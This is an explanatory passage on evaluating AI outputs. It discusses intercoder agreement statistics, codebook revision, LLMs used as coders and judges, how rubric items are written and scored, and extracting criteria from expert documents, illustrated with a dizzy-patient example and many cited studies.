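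Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". As McDonald and colleagues point out, Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff gives 0.800 as the customary minimum for alpha and 0.667 as the lowest value that can support tentative conclusions. UCSB Library Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "moderate". A value of 0.70 could therefore be "substantial" according to Landis and Koch, "moderate" according to UCSB, or enough only for tentative conclusions according to Krippendorff.

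The estimates are also less precise than the bands suggest. Even with 100 sentences, a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.60 runs from 0.44 to 0.76. For the kappa of 0.44, it runs from 0.12 to 0.77, which ranges from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers choose a target for agreement before coding and justify it. Without one, they can explain away almost any result. Among the papers reviewed, one team attributed a kappa of 0.61 to confusion about redundant codes, and another said its 0.54 showed that the codebook left room for subjectivity. Both explanations may be true, but a team with a stated target of 0.70 would have had to revise its codebook or admit that it had fallen short.

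### The codebook cycle

Agreement scores are most useful while the codebook is still changing, because they help a team find definitions that don't work. The usual cycle has four steps:

1. Two coders label a sample separately, using the draft codebook.
2. They compare labels and work out why they disagreed.
3. They revise the definitions, examples and rules.
4. They label a new sample separately and measure agreement again.

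For instance, one coder may label "Let us know if the dizziness gets worse" as contingency planning and the other as care coordination. They could add a rule that contingency planning must name a change in the patient's condition and what to do about it. The sentence does both, so they would label it contingency planning, and later coders wouldn't have to resolve the same disagreement.

The last step needs a new sample because a coefficient is meaningful only for text that the coders labelled before discussing it, according to Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*. If they relabel sentences they have just discussed, the coefficient partly measures how well they remember the discussion.

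Teams also need a way to settle disagreements that remain. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing code written by AI. Two researchers read 100 of the free-text answers, sorted the ideas into categories and wrote rules for applying the categories. They then coded the remaining answers separately, and a third person with more than 20 years' experience decided the cases they couldn't resolve.

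Revising the codes doesn't always raise agreement. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders and wrote short comments about it. Two researchers double-coded a sample and got a kappa of 0.68 for comments about particular traits and 0.71 for what seem to be comments about the overall experience. They then clarified definitions and rules about which code takes precedence, replaced ambiguous codes, removed codes that no comments supported, and excluded unclear or off-topic comments. In the second round, kappa rose to 0.82 for traits but fell to 0.61 for overall experience, just above their target of 0.60.

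Clearer definitions probably explain at least part of the rise. The fall could be due to chance, or to more precise codes giving coders more distinctions to disagree about. Kappa could also have dropped because one code became much more common after the revision, even if the coders matched just as often. Percent agreement and the counts for each code would help to separate these explanations. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues describe the second round as "post-consensus", so if it included comments the coders had already discussed, even the 0.82 may overstate how well they agreed independently. The researchers settled the remaining disagreements by discussion and coded the full dataset, although another cycle might have shown what had gone wrong with the overall codes.

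### When coders divide the text differently

All these statistics assume that the coders label the same units, and the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose a reply has ten sentences. One coder marks only "Call us if it gets worse" as a warning, and the other marks only "If you faint, call emergency services." Both would say that the reply contains a warning, so they agree if the unit is the whole reply. If the unit is the sentence, they agree only on the eight that neither marked. That is 80% agreement, but their kappa is −0.11 because they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance.

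Agreement is harder to measure when each coder also decides where a segment begins and ends. One coder might treat the nurse's request for blood pressure readings as a single segment, while the other treats "so the doctor can decide whether to change the dose" as a separate one. The two coders then have different numbers of segments. McDonald and colleagues add that the way researchers divide a text can alter its meaning.

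A team can avoid the problem by fixing the units first, for example by coding each sentence or having one person mark the segments for everyone. It can also compare codes for whole replies, which often suits criteria because a grader usually needs to know whether a reply warns the patient anywhere. But the coders in the example agree about the whole reply for different reasons, and one of them has overlooked the sentence about fainting. So it helps to have coders record the passage behind each label, even when the agreement statistic doesn't use it.

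### When low agreement removes a criterion

Some teams use an agreement threshold to decide which codes to keep. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user told one of 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts and then declined its suggestions to seek outside help. A language model, Grok 4.3, coded the chatbots' replies, and one researcher separately coded 100 of them. The team analysed only codes that were relevant to its questions and on which the researcher and the model agreed with a kappa above 0.60.

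Ten codes passed, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. The codes that failed included the type of person or service the chatbot recommended (0.54) and whether the chatbot accepted the user's wish to talk only to it (0.28).

Leaving out the second of these avoided publishing a rate that would have depended heavily on who did the coding. But a safety test should check whether a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to talk to nobody else, because that could do great harm. The codebook distinguished between replies that merely tell the user they don't have to contact anyone and replies that endorse talking only to the chatbot. This distinction is important but hard to apply to a warm, reassuring reply. Naming a crisis line is much easier to spot, and that code passed with 0.86. A rubric built only from the codes that passed would favour visible features over subtle ones.

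A low kappa shows that a measure isn't ready to use, but the quality it was meant to measure may still matter. Here the kappa compares only one person with one model, so the cause could be a vague definition or a mistake by either of them. Having two clinicians code the same replies would help identify the cause, and the team could then reword the definition and try again.

Nepal and colleagues did save another code this way. The researcher noticed that some replies guessed what was stopping the user from seeking help instead of asking, and then responded to that guess, for instance by mentioning that a service was free. The team separated asking from guessing, and the code for asking reached 99% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. But these two figures imply that both coders saw such a question in only four of the 100 replies and disagreed about one more. If they had disagreed about one of those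 four as well, kappa would have been about 0.74.

### The dispute over agreement scores

An agreement threshold makes sense only if two competent people should give a passage the same label, and some researchers reject that assumption. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke object to editors and reviewers who require coding reliability measures for all thematic analysis. They describe an anonymous reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias. In their approach, reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's interpretation is part of the method, so there is no neutral coding for a second person to reproduce.

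Training coders to agree can also make a criterion worse. If a doctor learns to code only the explicit meaning of the nurse's question about standing up, to match a coder with no medical training, kappa will rise but the codes will no longer record why the nurse asked it.

*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (O'Connor and Joffe, 2020) acknowledges that assessing agreement is controversial but argues that it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues recommend an agreement statistic when several people code different parts of a large dataset, when the codes are fixed in advance, or when the findings depend on counts. They consider it unnecessary when coding takes little interpretation or when codes are only a step towards broader ideas. Measuring agreement can also do harm if the pressure to agree pushes out minority perspectives. Of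 the 251 human-computer interaction papers whose methods they analysed, 139 described some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 used a statistic.

Projects that derive criteria usually need both approaches at different times. While a team is reading nurses' replies to find out what nurses do, a disagreement may lead to a new code, and calculating kappa adds little. Once the team reports that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, readers need to know whether other coders would have found a similar figure.

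People outside the team also have to use the criteria. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* distinguishes internal reliability, among the coders who wrote the codebook, from external reliability, which extends to people who did not. It warns that using statistics only for internal reliability can create an "illusion of rigor". Coders who have spent weeks in the same meetings may share rules they never wrote down. For criteria, a more useful test is to have a nurse who has never met the team apply the codebook.

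Other teams code by discussion and report no statistic. Riahi and colleagues had two analysts separately code the instructions that 27 teachers wrote for their chatbots. The analysts compared their interpretations, refined the codes, coded again and discussed the remaining disagreements until they reached consensus. This is reasonable for a dataset small enough for both people to read in full. However, one analyst may defer to the other, and nobody can check this later unless the team keeps the original labels. Riahi and colleagues also conclude that teachers specified chatbot behaviour more often in one field of the form than in another. McDonald and colleagues say a statistic may be useful for comparing frequencies in this way.

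In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined how 919 publications cited the 2019 paper. They found that researchers often combine a commitment to interpretation with expectations about coding, agreement and validation. They would prefer researchers to trace how they reached their understanding rather than rely on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". For a criterion, that could mean recording which replies suggested it, who objected and how the wording changed. Unlike a kappa, such a record would help a later team decide whether the criterion still applies to a new kind of output.

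### Language models as coders

Language models make it easy to code every response several times. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse 860 Microsoft developers' written answers about where they did and did not want help from AI. Each model proposed themes separately. GPT-5.2 merged the lists, and two researchers checked every theme against the answers cited for it. All three models then coded every answer with the approved codebook, and a theme counted if at least two of them assigned it.

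Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes, with a mean of 0.94. This is higher than any of the human coders' scores above, but the models may agree partly because they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies to reduce this risk. They also refined, merged or excluded themes with low agreement, which would tend to raise the average for the rest. The alpha compares the models only with one another. Human oversight came from the review of the codebook and from spot checks of the final codes, and the team acknowledges that models can produce plausible themes that do not fully reflect what people meant. (The team says it followed reflexive thematic analysis, which is hard to square with Braun and Clarke's view of agreement scores.)

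Models could agree on how to code an answer and still be wrong. One developer wrote "Everything" when asked where AI should help with tasks such as documentation and mentoring, but "Communicating with coworkers" when asked where it should not. Three models that saw only the first answer would probably all have coded it as a wish for help with every task. The team avoided this by showing the models both answers.

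Nepal and colleagues compared several models on the same codebook. Grok 4.3 judged that the chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support in 35% of 200 replies. Claude Opus 5 gave readable output for about two-thirds of those replies and made the same judgment in 14.5% of that subset. The missing replies may account for some of the gap. Still, although this code had passed the 0.60 threshold, its published rate might have been less than half as high with another model as coder. Grok 4.3 was much more consistent with itself. When it coded 5,200 replies three times, it gave the same label every time for between 83% and 99.5% of them, depending on the code, though a model can also repeat the same mistake each time.

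Coders can also agree on nearly every case and still disagree on the ones that matter most. Two models agreed on whether a reply recommended outside help in 98.6% of about 41,000 replies. But the study's main result depended on the reply at which each chatbot first stopped recommending help. In 209 (11.4%) of the 1,831 such replies with text, the second model found some kind of recommendation, though it did so with one of the less reliable codes. Nepal and colleagues found that this would change no chatbot's average by more than 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. The error made little difference here, but it could have been serious in a test where a single missed warning decides whether a model passes.

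### Agreement on the wrong codes

McDonald and colleagues distinguish reliability, getting the same answer again, from validity, getting the correct answer. A codebook can be reliable without being valid. If it defines a question as any sentence that ends in a question mark, two coders will agree perfectly, and both will miscode advice phrased as a question. A code for replies longer than 100 words would also get a kappa of 1, but it would not show whether the extra words helped the patient.

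Researchers need evidence other than agreement to find out whether codes are right. They can ask nurses whether each code describes something they do on purpose, or check whether replies with the code lead to fewer misunderstandings or missed emergencies. They also need someone to read the replies without the codebook, to find what it leaves out. If the codebook has no code for advice given before the facts are known, both coders will pass over "keep taking the medicine as prescribed", and their agreement will be just as high as if the advice were safe.

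## How do criteria become rubric items that produce a score?

Suppose the nurses agree that a reply to the dizzy patient should "plan for things going wrong". Two graders then read the model's draft, which ended with advice to call emergency services for fainting or chest pain. One thinks the draft meets the criterion. The other disagrees, because the patient still won't know what to do if the dizziness continues. Both readings fit the criterion because it leaves open how much planning is enough.

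To turn the criterion into a rubric item, the writer has to decide what could go wrong for this patient, what the patient should then do, and the minimum a reply must include to pass. One possible item is "Tells the patient to call emergency services for at least one of these: fainting, chest pain, trouble breathing." The draft meets this item, and both graders would now agree that it does. But the item is narrower than the criterion. If the nurses also want advice about dizziness that continues, they need a second item, such as "Tells the patient when to contact the clinic again if the dizziness continues."

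### Rules for writing items

Projects that write rubrics tend to use similar rules. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gave its rules to lawyers and finance professionals, and *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a nearly identical list to experts in Chinese law. The table applies the main rules to the dizzy patient example.

| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
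| One requirement per item | "Asks about missed doses and requests a blood pressure reading" | Two items, one for each |
| No overlap | "Names the warning signs" and "Explains when to get urgent help" | One item about when to call emergency services |
| Full coverage | Items for sympathy, questions and warning signs, but none for dangerous advice | The same items, plus one that takes points off for dangerous advice |
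| Checkable wording | "Shows good bedside manner" | "Acknowledges that the patient feels dizzy" |
| All the information the grader needs | "Gives the correct warning signs" | "Tells the patient to call emergency services for at least one of these: fainting, chest pain, trouble breathing" |

If a reply asks about doses but not blood pressure, a grader using the double item has to either fail the reply on that item or pass it despite the omission. With the overlapping items, a reply that omits warning signs loses points twice, as happened with MATRI's longer list of criteria. Only someone who already knows the correct warning signs can grade the last bad version, so an LLM judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge.

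The rules can conflict. Someone applying the first rule strictly might split the emergency item into "mentions fainting" and "mentions emergency services". A reply could then earn half the points for mentioning fainting without telling the patient what to do about it. Checkable wording can also miss tone, since a cold reply that acknowledges the dizziness still passes.

Experts don't always follow the rules either. Akyürek and colleagues print a finance item that gives 10 points for stating all four steps on a list, including same-day secured borrowing. An answer that states only three of the steps gets no points for that item. Another item gives 7 points for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance, so an answer that never mentions secured borrowing misses at least 17 points.

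### Calculating the score

HealthBench items can carry positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A negative item describes something the response should not do. If the response does it, the grader marks the item as met and the response loses points.

Akyürek and colleagues allow whole numbers from −10 to +10, except 0. Their experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) to "critically detrimental" (−10 to −8), and then a number within that level. Choosing the level first should make the numbers more consistent, since most people can tell an essential point from a minor one more easily than a 6 from a 7.

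Here is a short rubric for the dizzy patient, applied to the model's draft:

| Item | Points | Does the draft meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call emergency services for at least one of these: fainting, chest pain, trouble breathing | +10 | Yes |
| Asks whether the patient has missed or doubled a dose | +6 | No |
| Acknowledges that the patient feels dizzy | +4 | Yes |
| Tells the patient to keep taking the medicine before anyone has a blood pressure reading | −8 | Yes |

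The usual score divides the points earned by the total positive points:

score = (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 6 / 20 = 0.30

Projects usually limit the result to between 0 and 1. Only the lower limit can change a score, because a response that meets every positive item and no negative one gets exactly 1. Without the lower limit, a reply that only told the patient to keep taking the medicine would get −8/20 = −0.40.

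Whether researchers apply the limit before or after averaging also affects the score. If a second reply scores 0.60, the two replies average 0.10. If the researchers first raise the −0.40 to 0, the average becomes 0.30, which hides how harmful the bad reply was. Akyürek and colleagues average first, then apply the limit. Chen and colleagues set no lower limit for LexRubric, and one small legal model averaged just below zero on the hardest consultation questions.

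### How the points change the result

Suppose another reply to the dizzy patient reads: "I'm sorry you're feeling dizzy. Have you missed or doubled any doses?" It meets the second and third items, so it scores 10/20 = 0.50, higher than the draft. If the penalty for the advice about the medicine were −3 instead of −8, the draft would score 11/20 = 0.55 and rank above this reply.

On the six-level scale, that change moves the advice from "critically detrimental" to "slightly detrimental". Two nurses could easily differ by that much if one was thinking of a patient whose blood pressure had dropped dangerously and the other of someone with mild, passing dizziness. A team should check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the points before it reports that one model is better than another.

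The short reply also got 0.50 without any warning about emergencies. Akyürek and colleagues count an answer as inadequate if it misses a critically important item, but in a simple sum other points can make up for the omission. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, partly deal with this by calling items worth 4 or 5 points (out of 5) mandatory and the rest optional. They still add all the items together but report mandatory and optional failures separately, because a score of 60% could mean that an answer lacks something essential or only some polish. For medical advice, it would be safer to fail any reply that misses a mandatory item, whatever its total.

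*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold on the total instead. Each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 equally weighted items, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. Zheng and colleagues chose ten because physicians' own answers to a sample of the cases met about ten on average. An answer that meets 12 items gets 3/21 = 0.14, compared with 12/30 = 0.40 on a plain average. The threshold stops a model from getting credit for a few scattered facts. But an answer could still pass without the one item that might save the patient's life, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious different errors are.

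Whether an item penalizes a fault or rewards its absence affects the score. Suppose the writer replaced the −8 item with "Does not tell the patient to keep taking the medicine before anyone has a blood pressure reading", worth +8. The total positive points would rise to 28, and the same draft would get 14/28 = 0.50, up from 0.30. A blank reply would get 8/28 = 0.29.

Akyürek and colleagues therefore have writers describe what is present in an answer, whether good or bad. To compare categories of items, they also rescale the score by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the range of possible totals. For the draft, this gives (6 + 8) / (20 + 8) = 0.50 with either wording.

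### Items for one question or for many

An item about missed doses suits only some patients' messages, while a shared criterion such as "asks for important missing information" applies to nearly all of them. Shared criteria take less work to write, and they let researchers compare models on one quality across thousands of questions. But the grader then has to decide which information is important for each patient, which is the step that most needs an expert.

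For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote most of the rubric items for individual conversations. Another 34 "consensus criteria" apply across many conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe these as behaviours on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as telling people in an emergency to get help.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used both kinds of item from HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 items, 85% were each specific to one conversation and 15% were consensus criteria. To calculate scores that left out advice about seeking care, the researchers could simply remove the shared criterion on emergency referral, but they had to find the question-specific items by searching for phrases such as "see a doctor".

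For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues had legal experts agree on eight shared standards before anyone wrote items for particular questions. The standards set different expectations for different situations. The one on seeking information, for example, distinguishes questions that contain enough context from those that lack a key fact. This should stop one expert from rewarding a follow-up question that another would penalise as unnecessary.

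Three experts worked on each question and were each paid about $44 to $74 per question, for a total of about $154,000 across 872 questions. The team then tested the rubrics on answers from the large, medium and small versions of one model. It flagged rubrics that gave a smaller version a clearly higher score than a larger one, or that gave them nearly the same score. A model-based workflow proposed repairs, experts checked them, and the team dropped questions whose rubrics still separated the answers poorly. This left 649 questions with 12,337 rubric items, which brought the expert cost to about $237 per remaining question. The test is a good way to find vague items, but it may also remove questions on which the smaller model gave the better answer, for instance by saying less.

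Akyürek and colleagues had 182 professionals write a separate rubric for each of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Each rubric has 10 to 30 items, for a total of 19,356. Each item has a category, such as "handling uncertainty", so researchers can compare models on a general quality even though the items differ from task to task. A second expert reviewed each rubric and gave its author feedback. Later, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the items. They checked whether each item was well constructed, accurate and relevant, so the figure doesn't show whether a rubric left something out or whether its point values were right.

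Sharma and colleagues wrote rubrics for 101 requests for long research reports. One person drafted each request and its items, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. The 2,593 items took more than 2,800 hours of work, or over an hour each. The paper's experts had a strong background in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but were not specialists in each topic. Their items are therefore weaker evidence of professional standards than items that practising lawyers wrote about law.

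Zhang and colleagues tried to get items relevant to each question without writing a new rubric every time. They and a panel led by a physician reviewed about 4,000 real questions to a health assistant and built RubricsTree, a branching list of more than 100 yes-or-no items. A language model selects the items that apply to each question, and its selections matched the experts' 81% of the time. If the model wrongly leaves out the item on emergencies, a reply that fails to warn of an emergency can still get full marks.

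RubricsTree also sets the points automatically, by dividing the weight equally at each branch. If there are two main branches, one with two items and the other with five, each item in the first has a weight of 0.25 and each item in the second has a weight of 0.10. An item's weight therefore depends on how many other items share its branch, which may be unrelated to how much the item matters to a patient.

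### Checking an LLM judge against experts

*Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a separate request for each item. To check a judge like this, researchers compare its marks with experts' marks on a sample of items.

Percent agreement has the same weakness for judges as for coders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians marked about 77% of the cases in HealthBench's test of judges as met. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore reach about 77% agreement.

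Macro F1 corrects for this. Researchers calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, once for "met" and once for "not met", then average the two. The judge that always answers "met" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 for "met", so its F1 is 0.87. Its F1 for "not met" is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

Sharma and colleagues report that HealthBench's own judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a response and one consensus criterion. Between two and five physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician with the others who had marked the same case and got 0.672, so the judge agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

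This test covers only the 34 consensus criteria, while most items in a typical HealthBench rubric are specific to one conversation. The judge may do better on those items, since "asks about missed doses" is easier to check than "asks for important missing information". But an item about a rare drug interaction could be harder to check.

Akyürek and colleagues tested model judges on question-specific items by having two experts and several models mark two models' answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The team used o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts almost as well. For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues also got 0.589 between their judge and three legal experts.

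Two judges can match experts about equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* used the open model Gemma 4 31B as a judge, and its agreement with experts was close to GPT-4.1's, with a macro F1 of 0.698. But Gemma was stricter, and scored one model 6.4 percentage points lower on the consensus criteria than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

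A judge may misread negative items by taking "met" to mean "good", and so mark a harmless reply as meeting an item about dangerous advice. That mistake would lower the score of the nurse's own reply to the dizzy patient from 1.00 to 12/20 = 0.60. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues tell the judge that "met" means only that the response fits the description, and they include examples of negative items in the instructions.

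### Partial credit and wording

The draft named two of the nurse's three warning signs, so a grader might want to give it partial credit. Sharma and colleagues tested partial credit with nine human graders and three LLM judges. With three options (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), the judges' agreement with the humans, measured by macro F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57. Agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

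They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because three options are harder to match than two. Random guessing would get about 0.50 with two equally common options and 0.33 with three. The choice also didn't change the ranking of the three research systems they tested, although the best one scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it. Yes-or-no grading is still the better default, because a rubric writer who thinks part of an answer deserves credit can make that part a separate item.

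Small changes in wording also affected the judges. Adding short examples to the items raised yes-or-no agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model rewrote the items with extra qualifications and examples, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues suspect the rewriting changed what the items meant. A team that uses a model to polish its rubrics should still have the experts read the result, even though models have improved since then.

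### Does splitting criteria help the judge?

If yes-or-no items are easier to grade, breaking a broad criterion into several of them should bring a judge's scores closer to experts' scores. The results for RubricsTree seem to support this strongly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an earlier system that scored answers on broad principles. The intraclass correlation with experts' scores was 0.88 for RubricsTree and 0.29 for the earlier system, and kappa was 0.79 and 0.43, respectively.

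However, besides the format of its items, RubricsTree also has different criteria, selects them for each question and weights them differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from splitting. Only one of the six raters was a physician, and the 532 evaluation questions are private.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) got less encouraging results in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They measured how far LLM judges' scores were from experts' scores, as a share of the scoring scale. With the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 0.134 on school essays, compared with 0.159 for three non-experts. On answers about biology, its average error was 0.120, compared with 0.187 for another three non-experts. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, only GPT-4.1's advantage on essays was statistically significant.

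They also had a model split the rubrics for two of their tests into smaller criteria with separate weights. GPT-4.1's error on the essays stayed close to 0.136. On the other test, which judged whether models had gone along with harmful requests, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. That judgment is already close to a yes-or-no question, so the extra criteria may have diluted it.

On the biology test, which came with experts' lists of required points, the researchers had the judge models mark one point at a time. Errors fell for the three smaller models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), and rose slightly for the two larger ones. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and all the judges were older models.

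Who split the rubrics into items may explain why these results seem to conflict. People refined RubricsTree's items against thousands of real questions, while a model divided RAND's rubrics. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A team can compare the two approaches on its own task by having experts score a sample of answers, then checking whether a judge that uses the whole rubric or one that marks each item separately agrees more closely with the experts.

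### Agreement that comes from the shared rubric

An easier check is to compare LLM judges with one another. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) show in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* why this can mislead. They had three leading models judge answers to 100 writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. When the judges shared only the names of five dimensions (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and still wrote their own scoring criteria, the average correlation rose to about 0.62.

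The increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the final correlation, so Song and colleagues conclude that shared structure alone accounts for 62% of the agreement. Giving the judges a complete shared rubric added almost nothing on average. This part of the study used answers from only two models, so the percentage may not apply to other tasks or to detailed expert-written items.

People who grade different qualities are likely to disagree, and one purpose of a rubric is to make them grade the same ones, so the rise in agreement isn't necessarily a sign of bad judging. But, as with coders who share a codebook, agreement between judges doesn't show that the rubric is good. The study had no human scores, so it can't show which judgments were right.

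The judges ranked 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Errors on single answers tend to average out when researchers rank models over many questions. They matter much more in training, where each answer receives its own reward.

In one task, a model wrote an investor pitch for a for-profit company that would tutor schoolchildren in China. The three judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and revenue projections. None noticed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the researchers had the judges recall relevant knowledge before grading, one still gave 9.9, but the others gave 6.5 and 3.7. Agreement fell because two judges had found real problems. An expert who knew about the ban could write it into a rubric item, and all three judges could then check for it without having to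 remember it.

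## Can models extract criteria from expert documents?

Criteria are expensive mainly because they take experts' time. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 people with professional training in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting set 80 report-writing tasks, write the criteria and grade three models' answers. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, for a total of 800 to 1,600 hours. Reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement during the process.

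Experts have already written many case reviews, market reports and survey articles for purposes other than evaluating AI. A language model can read thousands of these documents, so several teams have tried to extract criteria from them instead of commissioning new work from experts.

### From documents to criteria

Suppose a hospital has 30 pharmacists' written reviews of patients with side effects. Extraction would go roughly like this:

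1. A model lists the questions that each review answers, such as "Did the water tablet add to the effect of the blood pressure medicine?"
2. It merges questions that different reviews share.
3. It removes whatever belongs to a single case, which leaves "Could another medicine the patient takes explain the symptom?"
4. It turns each question into items that a grader can mark.
5. Experts compare the items with the original passages.

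This is much like manual coding, and the third step takes the most judgment. The model has to remove enough detail that the item doesn't fit only patients on water tablets, but not so much that it becomes "considers other causes", which almost any reply could meet.

### Questions from 3,079 financial reports

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, applied this kind of procedure to 3,079 Chinese financial research reports issued by 64 institutions between January and September 2026. They wanted criteria for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and then write a report.

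The team sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth, with typically 30 reports in each. One model listed and merged the questions that the reports answered, and a second model checked the matches. The team dropped most questions that fewer than three reports addressed. For each remaining question, it used models to write general requirements for an answer, without company names or dates, and to split them into yes-or-no checkpoints. This produced 921 questions with 8,160 checkpoints.

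One question about oil and gas producers, drawn from 14 reports on 14 different firms, is which capabilities give the firm an advantage over its peers and whether the advantage can last. One of the source reports discussed a gas field and another a sales network, but the question's checkpoints mention neither. Instead, a graded report gets credit for supporting the capability with figures, comparing the firm with named peers, and explaining what could sustain or erode the advantage. A report that uses an industry average instead of named peers gets no credit for the comparison.

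The human check was limited to the first author, a graduate student in finance, who compared 297 of the original questions with their merged versions and judged 78% of the matches faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% unfaithful. No independent expert reviewed the list.

### One report as the standard

A single report covered only about half of its type's questions (a median of 54% across the types). Each report had helped to create the list it was measured against, but coverage was still 53% when the researchers left out the report's own contribution. Coverage varied by type, with a median of 73% for reports on individual companies and 33% for reviews of past events.

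The researchers then tested whether the choice of report matters for evaluation. Each of their tasks came from the topic of one report, so they rescored ten agents using only the questions which that report had addressed. Scores rose by an average of 10.5 points out of 100. The agents' ranking also changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60 against the ranking from the full list. (Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With ten agents, 0.60 means that 9 of the 45 pairs swapped places.)

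Part of this change comes from having fewer questions and keeping more of the common ones, on which agents do better. Random sets of the same size raised scores by 1.2 points, and random sets with the same mix of common and rare questions raised them by 5.6. The remaining 5 points or so are specific to the particular report, perhaps because a task based on a report tends to call for the analyses that the report emphasised.

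Any method that treats one expert's answer as the standard partly measures how much a draft resembles that answer. If the standard is one nurse's reply to the dizzy patient, a draft that sensibly asks about other medicines gets no credit for it, because that nurse didn't ask. Under the edit-F1 measure, it would lose points. When the researchers picked one report per type at random, the top-ranked agent changed in 24% of draws, but it never changed with three reports per type. Ten reports covered 96% of the questions, though the list of questions came from the same pool of reports.

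Merging criteria from many experts creates the opposite problem, because the list can include more than any one of them would deliver. A typical "consensus" question, which most reports of its type address, appears in 68% of them. A typical "differentiating" question appears in 28% but counts double in the score. By a rough estimate from these figures, an analyst's report would score about 43 out of 100 even if it perfectly answered every question it took up. The ten agents averaged 49 to 60 with one LLM judge and 42 to 51 with another. The analysts may have left questions out because their readers didn't need the answers, so these scores don't mean that the agents write better reports.

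### Survey articles, published standards and feedback

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used survey articles, in which researchers summarise the work on a topic. A model took questions and reference answers from sections of these articles and wrote rubric items for each question. This produced 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with 160,000 rubric items. Only about 61% of the items in the final rubrics came from the articles. The model wrote the rest from memory, then merged and ranked the two sets.

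Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked a sample of the items. They thought 84% to 86% deserved at least a sentence in the answer, whether they came from articles, the model's memory or both. The items from memory were more often empty, unclear or wrong (11%), partly because some cited papers that do not exist. So the main measured benefit of the articles was fewer invented sources. The annotators rated only items that the model had produced, so their ratings give little evidence about what it missed.

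The rubrics also slightly increased an LLM judge's agreement with experts' preferences between two answers, from 71% to 74%. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. Each question comes from one survey article, so these rubrics may also depend on one team's choices, although a survey draws on many papers.

In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people extracted the criteria. A panel of experts organised 80 published standards from 20 fields, such as guidelines for reporting research, into 7 dimensions, 25 subdimensions, 46 criteria and 101 rubric items. Ten other experts reviewed the dimensions and criteria. All 50 benchmark tasks use the same 101 items, and a subject expert added guidance on what each report should contain.

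An analyst's report shows what one analyst did, and someone still has to argue that others should do the same. A reporting guideline already states what its authors think a report should include, but guidelines tend to be general, which is probably why DEER needed experts to write guidance for each task.

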